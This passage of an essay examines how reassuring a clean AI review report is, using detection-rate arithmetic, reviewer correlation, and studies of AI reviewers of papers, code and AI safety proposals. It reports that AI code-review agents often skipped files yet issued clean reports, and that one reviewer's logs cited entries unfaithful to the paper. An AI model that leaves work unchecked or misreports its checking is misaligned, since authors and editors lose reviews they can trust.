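False alarms make a clean report less informative. If the reviewer objects to a share f of the sound papers, the term (1 − p) in the formula becomes (1 − p)(1 − f). With a detection rate of 71% and false alarms on 30% of sound papers, the chance of an error after a clean report is 15% instead of 11%. If the reviewer objects to 71% of sound papers, the chance returns to 30%, because the reviewer then passes flawed and sound papers equally often.

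AI reviewers rarely give a scientific paper a completely clean report. The systems in Litvak's table made between 12 and 70 comments per paper. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made an average of about nine complaints per clean machine-learning paper. An editor is therefore more likely to see a list of complaints, none of which looks fatal, and treat that as a clean report.

This lowers the effective detection rate, because the reviewer has to find the error and make it stand out. In *FLAWS*, GPT 5 included the planted error in its top ten passages 39.1% of the time, but in its top three only 19.2%. If an editor reads only the top three and none looks serious, the chance that the paper contains an error is 26%, compared with 21% if the editor checks all ten. Both figures assume that the editor recognises the error on reading the passage.

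#### Different errors, different reassurance

A single report can be good evidence about one kind of error and poor evidence about another. The next table uses GPT-5.5's detection rates on astrophysics papers when given the one-sentence request. It assumes that each kind of error appears in 30% of papers.

| Kind of error | Detection rate | Chance that one remains after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
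| Numerical | 80% | 8% |
| Mathematical | 74% | 10% |
| General, such as contradictions between sections | 67% | 12% |
| Misreported citations | 22% | 25% |

For the seven deletions that every system missed in Litvak's test, a clean report would leave the chance at 30%. In one of these papers, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (recording the planned analysis in advance) and about reporting every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask whether this had happened, but none of the systems did.

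Suppose a paper has three errors and the reviewer has a 71% chance of catching each one independently. The reviewer will catch at least one error 98% of the time but all three only 36% of the time, so authors who correct everything in the report will usually still have at least one error left. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because Zubeldia and colleagues found that catching one planted error in a paper did little to predict whether a reviewer would catch another.

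### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they would miss only about 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and they still miss 40%.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured this overlap for six reviewing systems or groups of systems on the astrophysics papers. They used a correlation that is 0 when two reviewers catch the same errors no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they catch exactly the same errors. The values ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. With a correlation of r, the share of errors that both reviewers miss is

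(1 − d)² + r × d(1 − d)

For two reviewers that each catch 60%, and papers of which 30% are flawed, this gives:

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Chance of an error after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.27 | 22% | 9% |
| 0.54 | 29% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% |

Skepthical and Claude Code with the long instructions overlapped little, with a correlation of 0.27 overall and about 0.04 on citations and numbers. Skepthical was the best system on citations because it reads the cited papers, and Claude Code was the best on numbers because it writes scripts to test them. The highest correlation, 0.54, was between a public AI reviewer from Stanford and three general models with the short request. So a second reviewer is probably most useful if it works differently from the first.

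Running the same model again is much less useful. Litvak's reruns caught no additional errors, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, explain why repetition can fail. They looked for questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times in a row. A method that looks for disagreement between a model's answers detected most of these errors no better than chance, and did worse on some sets. Larger models in the same family made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones.

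A different model was less likely to make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. But Tan and colleagues tested older models on short factual questions and measured errors in answering. A second model that doesn't make a mistake itself could still overlook it in a long paper.

Pooling reviewers catches more errors. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 errors, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and all eleven systems together caught 93. But if the systems' misses had been unrelated, only about 0.02 of the 100 errors would have been expected to escape all eleven, and seven did. Some errors are hard for every system, and more reviewers of the same sort won't find them.

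The eleven systems also made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. A pool that makes hundreds of comments per paper will practically never produce a clean report, so someone still has to decide which comments matter. If the pool did produce a clean report, its 93% detection rate would in theory leave only a 3% chance of an error.

### Who relies on AI reviews now

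Some academic institutions use AI reviews alongside human judgement. AAAI 2026, a major AI conference, added AI-written reviews as "an additional perspective alongside traditional human expert evaluations" (quoted in Xi et al.). Economics societies have brought Refine.ink's assessments into journal submission without handing over the decision to publish.

So these reviews aren't strictly unsupervised. They could become so in effect if a reassuring AI report led an editor to choose fewer referees or the referees to read less carefully. It isn't known whether this happens, because the studies of AI reviewers measure what the reviewers find and not how readers respond. That makes the third premise of the argument the least tested. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where the audit of anaemia records found that physicians accepted unjustified conclusions without question.

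A reader also can't judge an AI reviewer's detection rate from how good its reviews seem. People preferred *ProReviewer*'s reviews to those of every rival system on three of four quality measures, but it mentioned only 27% of planted errors, and the best rival mentioned 21%.

Litvak found Refine.ink to be among the best systems at spotting problems with methods, statistics and consistency, but among the weakest on causal inference. This matters for economics journals because much of modern economics consists of causal claims. The test used psychology papers and the tool may have improved since June 2026, but an editor would want to know about this weakness before treating a report that raises no causal problems as a good sign.

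#### Code

A software team can let an AI reviewer decide whether to merge a change into the main program. A clean report then leads directly to a merge, with no editor in between. Automatic tests offer some protection, because a failed test shows the reviewer where to look. But the reviewer gets no such hint about a flaw that the tests don't cover, such as a security hole.

The reviewer's log can at least show which files it skipped. Smyth and colleagues found that AI agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of their reviews. An agent can't find an error in a file it skipped, however well it scores on a test. A team could require the reviewer to list what it checked, and reject a clean report that leaves out a file. But a log doesn't guarantee a careful check. *ProReviewer* reports that, in an audit of its log, only 87.2% of the entries cited in its reviews were faithful to the paper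 under review.

#### AI safety research

AI safety research often lacks even the equivalent of a failed test. For example, to detect whether a model is being deceptive, researchers have to work out what it believes and intends, and they have no answer key to check their conclusions against. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, argue that automating such research might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces people's ability to manage its risks. They tested how well models judge research proposals, which is one part of that research.

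Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. The models then had to pick the better proposal in each pair.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Almost all the models scored within the range that chance could explain. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so skill at those tests may not carry over to this task.

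*TASTE* tests whether a model can choose the better of two proposals. This is easier in one respect than reviewing a single proposal, because the model knows that one of the two is worse. A model that can't make this choice reliably may also fail to notice, without being asked, that a plan is poor. However, *TASTE* doesn't measure error detection, and a proposal that experts dislike isn't necessarily wrong.

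The comparison with researchers has weaknesses. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%, which suggests that many of these judgements are close. They could also revise their scores after talking to a colleague, while the models judged alone. One reader of the version of *TASTE* on the discussion site LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions.

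### The case for using AI reviewers anyway

AI reviewers do find real errors without being told where to look. Skepthical raised 106 complaints about 15 real astrophysics papers with no planted errors, and the graders judged only three of the complaints clearly false, though some of the rest were ambiguous and Skepthical's own mathematics checker helped with the grading. Fort's scanner found real flaws in FreeBSD, and Gemini found the error in the cryptographers' paper. Litvak notes that a group at the University of Chicago planted errors in papers from eight fields and found 71.6% of them with its best system, so the result for psychology wasn't a fluke.

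Human reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment also missed most errors, finding about three of the nine major ones in each paper, or roughly 31%. By the same calculation as before, a clean report from one such reviewer leaves a 23% chance of an error. The errors in that experiment were different from those in the AI tests, so this doesn't show that AI reviewers are better. But if missing most errors is a reason to distrust a clean AI report, it is also a reason to distrust many clean human reports.

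Partial review can also be far better than none. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper, or roughly four cents for each planted error it caught. At that price, even a reviewer with a low detection rate is worth using if someone can check its findings with little effort. This is a good reason to read an AI reviewer's findings, but a much weaker reason to trust a clean report.

Whether the AI reviewer helps or harms overall depends on what it replaces. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 papers are flawed, and that a human referee catches 31% of the errors. The referee alone would miss 207. An AI reviewer that catches 71% would miss 87, and the two together would miss 60 if their misses were unrelated. But an AI reviewer that catches only 4.3% would miss 287. An editor who dropped the referee whenever that reviewer's report was clean would publish 80 more flawed papers than before, and might feel more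 confident about them.

Unlike a human reviewer, the same AI model can review papers for thousands of authors and journals. Authors can run it before they submit and correct the errors it finds. In the example with a detection rate of 71%, this would reduce the number of flawed papers from 300 to 87, which is a large benefit. If the journal then ran the same model, it would probably miss those 87 again, as Litvak's reruns suggest. All 1,000 papers would get a clean report, so the reports would not help the editor identify the ones that were still flawed.
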